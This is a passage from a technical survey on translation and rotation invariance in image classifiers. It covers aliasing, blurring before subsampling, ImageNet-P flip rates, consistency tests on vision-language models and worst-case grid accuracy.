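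If the responses are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping the first, third and fifth gives 1, 1, 1. After a cyclic shift by one position, the same step gives 0, 0, 0. The original pattern alternates too quickly for the coarser grid to represent, so the result is a false constant pattern whose value depends on the original pattern's position. This is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels appear to turn backwards in films when the camera takes too few pictures per turn.

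In this example, a shift by two positions is harmless because the subsampling grid picks out the same values again. The factors of successive subsampling steps multiply. Azulay and Weiss calculate a combined factor of 45 for InceptionResNetV2, a network with 134 layers by their count. The architecture therefore guarantees an unchanged result only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 45 pixels, which is one shift in 45² = 2,025. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found the same periodic pattern in the accuracy of modified VGG networks. Accuracy peaked when the shift matched the spacing of the pooling grid and dipped in between.

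Subsampling does not always lose information. By the sampling theorem, the kept responses determine all the others if the grid has at least two points for each cycle of the finest detail. Each response r(x) is then a weighted sum of the responses r(xᵢ) on the grid:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Adding this up over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ), with K = Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)

Because K is the same for every grid point, the sum of the kept responses is a fixed fraction of the sum of all responses. A shift doesn't change the sum of all responses, so it doesn't change the sum of the kept ones either. This suggests blurring the responses before subsampling, as signal engineers have long done, so that no detail is too fine for the grid.

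In a neural network, blurring is not enough. Azulay and Weiss show why with a row of seven values that contains a single spike:

| Step | Spike | Spike moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 (sum 1) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 1) |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 (sum 16) | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 (sum 16) |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) |
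| ReLU with a bias of 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 6, 0, 0 (sum 6) |

The sums still agree after subsampling because the blur spreads the spike equally over the two possible grids, with 4 + 4 on one and 1 + 6 + 1 on the other. The last step is a ReLU, which most convolutional networks apply after each layer. It sets negative values to zero, and with a bias it acts as a threshold. In the table, values above 5 pass through unchanged. A standard ReLU would subtract 5 first, leaving 1 instead of 6, but the sums, 0 and 1, would still differ.

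After thresholding, the network detects the spike in one position but misses it in the other. Blurring guarantees invariance only if every later step is linear, and a ReLU is nonlinear. The size of the effect depends on the network's learned weights and biases.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the view that subsampling causes these changes. Azulay and Weiss trained two AlexNet-style networks, one with subsampling and one without, and both reached about 80% accuracy. The network without subsampling never changed its label under a one-pixel shift, even on shrunken images with a black background, which it had not seen in training. But without subsampling, every layer has to process the full resolution, which takes too much computation to be practical for ImageNet-sized images.

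### Why training on shifted pictures does not solve the problem

Training on random crops makes an image and its copy shifted by one pixel equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches the network to be invariant only on images that resemble the training images. Training penalises errors only on the training images, so a network can reach zero training error without being invariant on other images.

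ImageNet pictures are also quite uniform in composition. Photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. For example, nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the face. For more than 900 of the 1,000 categories, a statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that objects appear equally often at all positions and sizes.

The figures may be higher on a black canvas because the object is much smaller than in training. To test this, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture. At sizes near 220 pixels, close to what most of the networks expect, a one-pixel change in position or size changed the predicted label in about 10% of cases. Near 100 pixels, the figure for the more modern networks was about 30%. Part of the rise may occur simply because one pixel is a larger fraction of a smaller object.

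A second test avoids this problem because it uses only crop shifts. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each of 1,000 pictures was by comparing its features with those of its ten most similar training pictures. For the most typical pictures, both the rate of label changes and the mean absolute change were close to zero. For the least typical, such as a dog photographed from a distance among other objects, the rate of label changes approached 30%. The mean absolute change rose too, which would not happen if the labels changed only because networks are less sure about unusual pictures and a small change in the scores is enough to change the label. A network's confidence also predicted sensitivity in other networks, but apparently less well than typicality did.

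Adding more kinds of shifted pictures to the training set has a similarly narrow effect. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained on reduced pictures with a black background became more stable on such pictures, and one trained on enlarged crops became more stable mainly on enlarged crops. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that either network had learned invariance to shifts in general.

The average rate of prediction changes on a test set depends heavily on how many unusual pictures the set contains. A figure of 6.1% on ImageNet could be far too low for a camera that often records small or distant objects.

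### Blurring inside the network

Zhang's work is the best-known attempt to apply the engineers' remedy of blurring before subsampling. Designers had mostly chosen between average pooling, which blurs, and max-pooling, which doesn't blur but usually gives better accuracy. Zhang showed that a network can combine max-pooling with blurring, because max-pooling consists of two operations. The first takes the maximum of neighbouring values at every position, which is equivariant. The second keeps only alternate results, which causes aliasing, so the blur belongs between the two operations.

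For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, treated as cyclic, the maximum of each value and the next one is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping every second value gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the sum doubles from 2 to 4. Blurring the maxima with weights ¼, ½, ¼ before subsampling gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 without the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 with it. These results differ much less, and both add up to 3.

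Zhang added such blurs to several ImageNet networks and retrained them. These are the results for the filter with weights proportional to 1, 4, 6, 4, 1:

| Network | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 85.1% | 88.3% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
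| ResNet-101 | 89.8% | 91.7% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

Blurring raised consistency for every network. Accuracy rose or stayed level, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information. For ResNet-50, blurring increased consistency more than three times as much as doubling the number of layers did. With blurring, ResNet-50 still gave two random crops of the same picture different labels in 8.7% of cases, about a fifth less often than the 10.8% without it.

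Blurring had a much larger effect on CIFAR-10 when the training set contained no shifted pictures. A wider blur raised the consistency of a VGG network from 88.1% to 98.1%. With shifted training pictures, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%. Zhang also let training adjust the weights of the blur, which lowered consistency from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight filter, as one would expect if training does not directly reward invariance.

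Azulay and Weiss retested the ImageNet networks with their own protocols and concluded that blurring only partly solves the problem. A one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time on pictures shrunk to an unfamiliar size, and 20% of the time on atypical pictures with crop shifts. They attribute this to the ReLUs, as the spike example illustrates. Zhang's implementation may also contribute, because it leaves the first subsampling convolution of the ResNets and MobileNet without a blur, since running that layer at full resolution would have taken too much computation.

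In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) placed 200 cut-out objects at every possible position on a white canvas and compared the networks' features across positions. In ordinary networks, the similarity rose and fell in a regular grid pattern, as expected from subsampling. Blurring weakened or removed this pattern but helped much less when the positions were far apart. For the smaller objects, the average similarity between ResNet-50's features at the top-left position and those at other positions was 0.921 without blurring and 0.909 with it. A good score in a one-pixel test is therefore little evidence of how a network handles an object that moves across the whole frame.

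### Are newer networks less invariant?

In the first version of their paper, from 2018, Azulay and Weiss concluded that modern networks are more accurate than older ones but less invariant. They compared VGG-16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 on 200 images, moving each image across a larger canvas one pixel at a time. They counted how often a one-pixel shift moved the correct category into or out of the network's top five predictions. This happened least often with VGG-16, the oldest and shallowest of the three. They suggested that newer networks are less invariant because they blur less before subsampling. VGG-16 has five pooling steps in 16 layers, while ResNet-50 has only one in 50.

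Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*. They trained 12 architectures on video frames, each once from scratch and once starting from an ImageNet model. They then shifted the crop and measured the share of correctly classified frames that stayed correct. This share was higher for more accurate models. Gu and colleagues attribute Azulay and Weiss's finding to the larger canvas, on which objects appear at a size the networks were not trained on. They cite Azulay and Weiss's own result that networks become more stable as the embedded picture approaches its normal size.

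This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The 2018 paper repeated its test with crop shifts, and the newer networks still did worse. But it compared only three networks and counted entries into the top five predictions rather than changes in the predicted label.

Most of the later evidence from crop shifts favours Gu and colleagues. In Zhang's table, consistency rises from 78.2% for AlexNet to 88.5% for VGG-16 and 89.8% for ResNet-101. Azulay and Weiss report in the later version of their paper that their three networks fail at similar rates on equally typical pictures. The pooling explanation also has a weakness, because VGG-16's five pooling steps are all max-pooling, which by Zhang's analysis doesn't prevent aliasing.

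Lee and colleagues describe ResNet-50 as more fragile than AlexNet, but in their figures the comparison depends on which AlexNet layer is used. For the larger objects, the average similarity to the top-left position was 0.945 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.949 in AlexNet's second-to-last layer and 0.918 in its last.

On pictures like those in the training set, more accurate networks tend to change their labels less often. This may be partly because they have fewer near-ties between labels. One exception is OpenCLIP, a model trained on about two billion pictures, which was no more consistent under one-pixel crop shifts than ResNet-50 in Shifman and Weiss's test (94.4% against 94.5%). The ranking of networks may be different for small objects on an empty canvas.

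### Whole pixels and half pixels

A standard vision transformer subsamples an image by dividing it into non-overlapping patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turning each into one vector. A one-pixel shift moves some content across every patch border. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this grid as a distinct source of aliasing. To reduce the effect without changing the model, it averages the model's predictions over several grid positions, which requires one run per position.

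Michaeli and Soudry changed the network itself. On ImageNet, they compared three versions of XCiT-Small, a transformer that reduces the resolution through a series of convolutions. The shifts were cyclic, with sinc interpolation for half pixels. Consistency is the share of pictures that kept their original label after a random shift. Training times are for the same machine with eight graphics processors.

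| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

Adaptive sampling, introduced by Chaman and Dokmanić, chooses the subsampling grid based on the values being sampled. In the max-pooling example, the two grids hold the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and the network keeps the grid with the larger values. A one-pixel shift swaps the values of the two grids, but the network still keeps 1, 1, 1, 1. This guarantees that whole-pixel cyclic shifts do not change the prediction.

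After a half-pixel shift, both grids hold new values that lie between the old ones, so the guarantee no longer applies. The network's 100% covers only the shifts in the first test. The half-pixel test is also rather easy for this network, because any two half-pixel shifts that differ by whole pixels give it the same output, which leaves few separate chances to fail. Michaeli and Soudry expect it to do worse under arbitrary fractions of a pixel.

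The alias-free version treats the picture as samples of a smooth signal and tries to keep every step consistent with that signal. Before each subsampling, it removes detail too fine for the lower resolution. It temporarily raises the resolution before each nonlinear function to accommodate the fine detail the function creates, then filters that detail out. Its attention compares channels (the different kinds of features) across the whole picture instead of comparing positions, so shifting the picture leaves the comparisons unchanged.

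The remaining half a percent comes mostly from the nonlinear function, GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. GELU creates arbitrarily fine detail, which no fixed increase in resolution can fully capture. A polynomial would solve this because it can raise frequencies only by a limited factor. Squaring a wave, for instance, at most doubles its frequency, since cos²(t) = ½ + ½ cos(2t). When Michaeli and Soudry tried polynomials in a smaller version of the network, consistency rose to 99.7% for whole-pixel shifts and 99.6% for half-pixel shifts, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 65.8%.

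The alias-free network loses very little accuracy but takes seven times as long to train as the unmodified one. Its near-perfect scores are for cyclic shifts. Shifman and Weiss tested a convolutional network that works on similar principles and is guaranteed to be invariant to cyclic shifts. Its prediction stayed the same under 99.05% of random one-pixel crop shifts.

### Recent results for vision-language models

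Researchers have since applied similar tests to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These tests used cyclic shifts of several pixels rather than one, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for ImageNet networks. In the test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, five open models changed their answers for 4% to 8% of the shifted copies. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers for 7% and GPT-4o for 8%, though both are now well behind the best models.

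In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture was shifted by two pixels. The probability of its answer jumped widely from one shift to the next. In a near-tie it would have stayed around one half, so the size of the score change helps distinguish the two cases. The kind of question also made a difference. On one set of questions, at least one shift changed the answer for 31% of the pictures when the question was about counting objects, compared with 14% when it was about the scene as a whole.

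In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested the newer Qwen3-VL-2B on multiple-choice questions, with eight cyclic shifts per picture. The answer changed for 6.2% of the shifted copies, and 16.8% of the pictures had at least one changed answer. In one set of 27,944 shifted copies, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct. Accuracy therefore fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, although 4.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The rest of the 6.2% were presumably changes from one wrong answer to another.

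Wani and colleagues also report that larger models are not more stable. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 47% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 67% for the 12-billion-parameter model, although the larger model was more accurate. But these figures combine shifts with rotations, scalings and misleading text written onto the picture, and the larger model was far more sensitive to the text. For shifts alone, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the larger model was more stable in the Qwen2.5-VL family, with 24% of pictures affected at 3 billion parameters and 17% at 7 billion.

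## Flip rates across gradually shifted and rotated frames

A one-pixel test compares two versions of a picture, but a classifier connected to a camera receives a long series of slightly different pictures, and its label may change several times. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P (P for "perturbation") to measure this. It contains short artificial videos, each made by changing one ImageNet picture slightly from frame to frame. The main score depends on how often the label differs between neighbouring frames.

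### How the sequences are made

ImageNet-P has ten types of sequence for each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Four are geometric: translate, rotate, scale and tilt (a small rotation in three dimensions, like a change in camera viewpoint). The other six are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow and brightness. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, so a full test requires running the classifier more than 15 million times.

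In the geometric types, each frame is a slightly transformed version of the one before. In a translate sequence, the picture slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. After 30 steps it has moved 13% of the width of a standard 224-pixel picture. The paper gives no step size for the other three types, so readers cannot convert its rotation results, which are per step, into label changes per degree.

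Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the sequences as MP4 videos. This format normally uses lossy compression, so neighbouring frames may also differ slightly in their compression artefacts. Smaller versions exist for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and images 64 pixels wide.

### Flip probability and flip rate

Let there be m sequences of type p with n frames each, and let x(i, j) be frame j of sequence i. The flip probability of a classifier f is

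FP_p(f) = (number of pairs i, j with f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j−1))) / (m(n − 1)),

where i runs from 1 to m and j from 2 to n. A flip is a difference from the previous frame, whereas a label change is a difference from the original picture. Like the rate of label changes, the flip probability takes no account of accuracy.

The types differ in difficulty. AlexNet's label flips at 23.53% of scale steps but only 7.05% of tilt steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's result to get the flip rate, and average the flip rates over the ten types to get the mean flip rate:

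FR_p(f) = FP_p(f) / FP_p(AlexNet)

mFR(f) = average of FR_p(f) over the ten types

An mFR of 100% means that a network is as unstable as AlexNet on average, and lower values are better. Multiplying a flip rate by AlexNet's flip probability gives the network's own flip probability again. For ResNet-50 the results are:

| Type | AlexNet, flip probability | ResNet-50, flip rate | ResNet-50, flip probability |
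|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 11.01% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Rotate | 13.10% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Tilt | 7.05% | 57% | 4.0% |
| Scale | 23.53% | 48% | 11.3% |

A flip rate compares a network with AlexNet, so it doesn't show how often users will see the label change. ResNet-50, for example, has its highest flip rate on tilt, even though it flips least often there. Over a sequence of 30 steps, the probabilities in the last column give an average of about 1.5 flips for translate and 3.4 for scale. The smaller ResNet-18 flips at 15.6% of scale steps, or nearly five times per sequence.

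The translate figure of 4.8% is slightly below Azulay and Weiss's 6.1% and Shifman and Weiss's 5.5% for one-pixel crop shifts. ImageNet-P uses a different protocol, which moves the picture in only one direction and averages over positions up to 30 pixels from the start. Given this difference, the figures agree well. A one-pixel movement changes ResNet-50's label about one time in twenty on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

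### Jitter and drift

Comparing neighbouring frames is a good way to detect jitter, in which the label switches back and forth. It is a poor way to detect drift, in which the label moves away from the original one and stays away. Three sequences of five frames, with the labels A and B, show the difference:

| Labels | Flips between neighbours | Frames that differ from the first | Differences between frames two apart |
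|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B A | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| A B B B B | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| A B A B A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

The second sequence is the most stable of the three by flip probability, at 25%. But if A is the correct label, the classifier is wrong on every frame except the first. When each frame is compared with the first instead, this sequence ranks as the least stable.

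The flip probability also gives only a loose limit on drift. If the label flips on 4.8% of pictures at every step, then after ten steps it could differ from the original on anywhere from 0% to 48% of them, depending on how many flips are later reversed.

For the two noise types, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean first frame, because noisy copies have no natural order. The mFR therefore averages eight measures of how often predictions change between consecutive frames and two of how often they differ from the prediction on the clean frame.

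The last column of the table shows a variant with a larger step between frames, which they suggest using once networks have improved, since a larger step should cause more flips. It does cause more in the first sequence, but in the third it misses the instability entirely because the label returns to A at every second frame. This could happen in practice, since subsampling that keeps every second response treats one-pixel and two-pixel shifts differently. Anyone who uses the variant should also report the ordinary flip probability.

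The term "flip rate" has since acquired a second meaning. Wani and colleagues define an "instance flip rate" as the share of transformed copies that a classifier labels differently from the original picture. This corresponds to the third column of the table and is not divided by AlexNet's rate. Their 6.2% for shifts therefore cannot be compared with ResNet-50's 44%, which is a ratio between two networks' rates.

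### Changes in the top five

Some programs show users the five highest-ranked categories. For these, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how much the list is reshuffled between neighbouring frames. Let σ(i) be the new rank of the category that had rank i in the previous frame. Their distance is equivalent to

d = |min(σ(1), 6) − 1| + |min(σ(2), 6) − 2| + … + |min(σ(5), 6) − 5|.

d is the total number of places that the five categories have moved. A category that leaves the list counts as having moved to sixth place, however far it fell. If "otter" and "beaver" swap first and second place, d is 2. If the sixth category replaces the fifth, d is 1. If the order of all five is reversed, d is 12.

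Playing a sequence backwards can change its score. If the first category falls to sixth place and the other four each move up by one, d is 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. The reverse change gives only 5, because the category that rises from sixth to first place was not in the old list and adds nothing.

As with flips, Hendrycks and Dietterich average d over all steps, divide by AlexNet's value and average over the ten types. They call the result the mean top-5 distance (mT5D). AlexNet's average d for translate is 2.63. ResNet-50's is 64% of that, or about 1.7, which is less than one swap of neighbouring categories per pixel of movement.

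The two measures can move in opposite directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's intermediate values during training, lowered VGG-19's mFR from 66.9% to 65.1% but raised its mT5D from 78.6% to 80.5%. The network's first-ranked category became more stable, even though its top-five ranking became less so.

### What the average over ten types hides

Since only four of the ten types are geometric, a network can get a good mFR by handling noise and blur well. The results for VGG-19 and ResNet-50 show how much this matters:

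| | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| mFR | 66.9% | 58.0% |
| Average flip rate, six other types | 77.3% | 63.0% |
| Average flip rate, four geometric types | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| mT5D | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Average top-5 distance, four geometric types | 64.0% | 71.0% |

ResNet-50 leads by nine points on the mFR, almost entirely because of noise, blur and weather. On the geometric types, the two networks' predictions flip about equally often, and VGG-19 is slightly steadier under translation (41% against 44%). It also reshuffles its top five categories less. The mFR is therefore a poor basis for choosing the more shift-tolerant network.

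A training method can improve the mFR while making the geometric flip rates worse. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared ResNet-50 networks trained in ten ways. One method, Mixup, trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. It lowered the mFR from 58.0% to 56.4% but raised the flip rate for translate from 44.2% to 51.2%. The rates for rotate and tilt also rose, and the average over the four geometric types went from 50.3% to 53.4%.

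Publishing the result for each type avoids this problem and helps readers spot errors. Erichson and colleagues report an mFR of 54.4% for a network trained on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings, but the ten flip rates in their detailed results average 41.6%, so one of the two must be wrong.

### The choice of AlexNet as a baseline

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" for the division in a companion benchmark of corrupted pictures. This is true for a single type of image change, because dividing every network's result by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. In an average over several types, however, the baseline determines how much weight each type gets. With AlexNet as the baseline, each flip counts for more on types where AlexNet rarely flips.

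This changes the ranking in at least one case reported by Erichson and colleagues. One network was trained adversarially, using pictures with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Another was trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a picture and penalises the network if its predictions for the original and the blends differ.

| | Adversarial training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
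| Translate, flip rate | 25.7% | 26.9% |
| Rotate, flip rate | 31.3% | 32.3% |
| Tilt, flip rate | 30.5% | 36.4% |
| Scale, flip rate | 40.4% | 33.8% |
| Average flip rate | 32.0% | 32.4% |
| Average flip probability | 4.6% | 4.4% |

The adversarially trained network is slightly more stable by flip rate, but the AugMix network is more stable by flip probability. The rankings differ because AlexNet flips more than three times as often on scale as on tilt, so dividing by AlexNet's flip probabilities to get flip rates shrinks AugMix's advantage on scale. Neither average is the correct one. The plain average of flip probabilities gives most weight to the type of movement with the most flips, which depends on the step sizes the designers happened to choose. A user who knows which movements to expect could instead weight the types by how often each occurs.

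Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's mean flip rate (mFR) over all ten perturbation types from 58.0% to 33.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures from 76.1% to 63.9%.

### Training on the test transformations

Hendrycks and Dietterich want ImageNet-P to test how networks handle changes they have not been trained on, so they discourage training on its ten perturbation types and ask researchers who do to say so. They provide four separate types for tuning, of which only shear is geometric. They allow the usual random cropping and mirroring, although they acknowledge that cropping overlaps with translation.

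The exception is sensible, since a ban would have excluded almost every ImageNet network, but it means that the translate score does not measure how a network handles an unfamiliar movement. Scale is also partly familiar, because the usual crops vary in size before the program resizes them. Of the four tests, rotate and tilt better measure how a network with ordinary training handles unfamiliar changes.

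Erichson and colleagues propose NoisyMix, a newer training method that combines Mixup and added noise with the altered copies that AugMix uses. The alterations include rotating, translating and shearing, and the training directly penalises differences between predictions for original and altered pictures. Its low flip rates on translate and rotate are therefore partly a result of training on the same kinds of alteration that the test uses.

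| Type | Ordinary ResNet-50 | NoisyMix | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 44.2% | 20.5% | 54% |
| Rotate | 51.9% | 24.5% | 53% |
| Tilt | 56.9% | 27.7% | 51% |
| Scale | 48.1% | 26.3% | 45% |

However, the flip rate fell nearly as much for scale, which is not among the alterations that Erichson and colleagues list. It also fell by about half for tilt, though tilt resembles shearing, which is on their list. This suggests that the network learned some stability to movements beyond those in its training, at least to closely related ones.

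### Later scores

Scores on ImageNet-P improved quickly in the years after its release. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet. ResNeXt is a relative of ResNet whose layers contain many parallel branches.

| Network | Accuracy | mFR | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 46.1% | 70.5% |
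| Same architecture, with Instagram pictures | 82.2% | 38.8% | 58.2% |
| Largest version, with Instagram pictures | 85.4% | 27.8% | 52.9% |

The first two rows differ only in training data, so the extra images account for the 7.3-point fall in mFR. The larger network lowers it by another 11 points. Orhan argues that such benchmarks may track progress better than ordinary accuracy, because the gains on them were much larger. This does not follow for geometric invariance, since the mFR combines all ten perturbation types and the gains could be mainly in noise and blur.

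The much smaller ResNet-50 reached almost the same score when trained with NoisyMix, with an mFR of 28.5% and an accuracy of 77.6%. In *Self-training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification* (2020), Xie, Luong and colleagues reported an mFR of 12.2%, lower than both, for a network trained partly on unlabelled photographs.

Changes to the architecture have had smaller effects on the mFR. Zhang's blurring before subsampling lowered it from 58.0% to 51.2% for ResNet-50, according to the leaderboard that Hendrycks and Dietterich maintain. Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, give more useful figures for this subject because they tested only the four geometric types and published the flip probabilities themselves. They used ResNet-101:

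| Type | Unmodified | Zhang's blur | Hossain's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 4.15% | 3.70% | 2.26% |
| Rotate | 6.39% | 5.46% | 4.12% |
| Tilt | 3.96% | 3.37% | 3.22% |
| Scale | 10.85% | 8.41% | 6.98% |

Zhang's blur reduced flips under scaling by 22% but under translation by only 11%, although it was designed to make networks less sensitive to shifts. Hossain and colleagues found more fine detail in the deeper layers, so their network learns a blur that becomes stronger at each later subsampling step. They also replaced the ReLU with a function that leaves values below a learned threshold α unchanged, then rises more and more slowly to a maximum of 2α. With α = 9, inputs of 3, 10 and 43.3 give 3, 9.95 and 18.

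The second change addresses Azulay and Weiss's objection that ReLUs bring aliasing back after a blur. With diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels, Hossain and colleagues measured 91.2% consistency for the new blur with an ordinary ReLU, and 94.1% for both changes together. The combined design cut flips under translation by almost half, but flips under tilt by only 19%.

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), the largest comparison of architectures, trained 49 of them with the same techniques and ranked them by the plain average of their flip probabilities, without normalizing by AlexNet's. ResNeXt-101 came first, followed by WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, RepVGG-B3 and ResNet-101, all of them convolutional. The first two were also the most accurate, which fits the earlier finding that accurate networks tend to change their labels less. The transformer Swin-B was fifth in accuracy but not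 among the five most stable. Because the ranking again covers all ten perturbation types, it does not show that convolutional networks are more stable under geometric changes specifically.

The official leaderboard is out of date. Its best entry for a ResNet-50 is AugMix, with an mFR of 37.4%, almost nine points higher than NoisyMix's. As of March 2025, the repository had last been changed in August 2022. Researchers still count flips. Wani and colleagues did so in 2026, but they made their own shifted, scaled and rotated pictures and compared each with the original.

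CNS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, also changes pictures gradually. It uses an image generator to apply effects such as snow or a cartoon style at any chosen strength, so researchers can find the strength at which a classifier starts to fail. These effects alter weather and style and include no shifts, rotations, scaling or tilts, so CNS-Bench does not replace the four geometric perturbations in ImageNet-P.

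## Accuracy under the worst rotation and translation in a range

The flip probability covers small steps along a single path, such as a slide from right to left. Objects can also appear in photos at many other combinations of position and angle. Engstrom and colleagues fixed a range of rotations and shifts and measured how many pictures a classifier labels correctly at every combination in that range.

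Their range covers rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The grid combines 31 angles, 2 degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 transformations. On their ImageNet pictures, which are 299 pixels wide, the shifts in each direction are −24, −12, 0, 12 and 24 pixels. If y is the correct label of picture x,

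grid accuracy = share of pictures with f(T(x)) = y for all 775 transformations T.

A picture counts as an error if the classifier mislabels it at any point on the grid. The grid includes the untransformed picture, so grid accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Unlike the scores from Manitest and ManiFool, grid accuracy does not require a common distance for shifts and rotations. However, it does not measure how far an image can be shifted or rotated before the classifier fails, so an image misclassified at 2 degrees counts the same as one misclassified only at 30. Grid accuracy also requires predictions to be correct, so a classifier that always returns "dog" scores only the share of dogs in the test set.

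### Results on three datasets

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also measured random accuracy, which is the accuracy when each image gets one random transformation from the range.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Random accuracy | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
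| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Of the untransformed pictures that the networks label correctly, 41% on ImageNet, 26% on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10 keep the correct label at every grid point. The ImageNet network has the lowest accuracy on untransformed pictures but the highest grid accuracy.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) found a similar drop in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They trained a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times, and it averaged 92.1% ordinary accuracy and 9.5% grid accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy was 95.5% and grid accuracy was 18.9%. The two CIFAR-10 networks differ by only half a point in ordinary accuracy, but one has more than three times the grid accuracy of the other.

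Networks designed for geometric invariance did not do much better with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet whose layers are equivariant to 90-degree rotations, and its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid was 16.9%. On SVHN, they tested an Equivariant Transformer Network, which estimates the transformation applied to a picture and tries to undo it. Its grid accuracy was 13.2%, lower than the ordinary ResNet's.

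### Rotations, shifts and the border

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the grid search with shifts alone and with rotations alone. To check whether the networks failed because content had left the frame, they repeated the test with each picture on a black canvas, which kept the whole picture visible after every transformation. For this test, they trained separate networks on pictures with the black canvas.

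| Grid accuracy | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 83.4% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 28.0% | 23.8% | 15.4% |

Rotations cause more errors than shifts in every row, but the two ranges are not equally large. A 30-degree rotation moves the middle of an ImageNet picture's edge by about 77 pixels, more than three times the largest shift. A rotation of about 9 degrees would move that point 24 pixels, as far as the largest shift. The results therefore do not show that networks tolerate rotations less well than equally large shifts.

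Combining shifts with rotations matters most on MNIST. Shifts alone cause errors on 10% of the digits and rotations alone on 29%, so at most 39% fail under either alone. Both together cause errors on 74%, so at least 35% of the digits fail only when the two are combined.

Lost border content doesn't explain the ImageNet errors, because accuracy didn't recover on the black canvas, which preserves that content. Grid accuracy fell by about half, from 31.4% to 15.4%, although the canvas network's ordinary accuracy was nearly as high (73.6%). Lost content may explain much of the effect of shifts on CIFAR-10, where accuracy dropped 26 points from its ordinary level in the main test but only 8 on the canvas.

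### The search is part of the measurement

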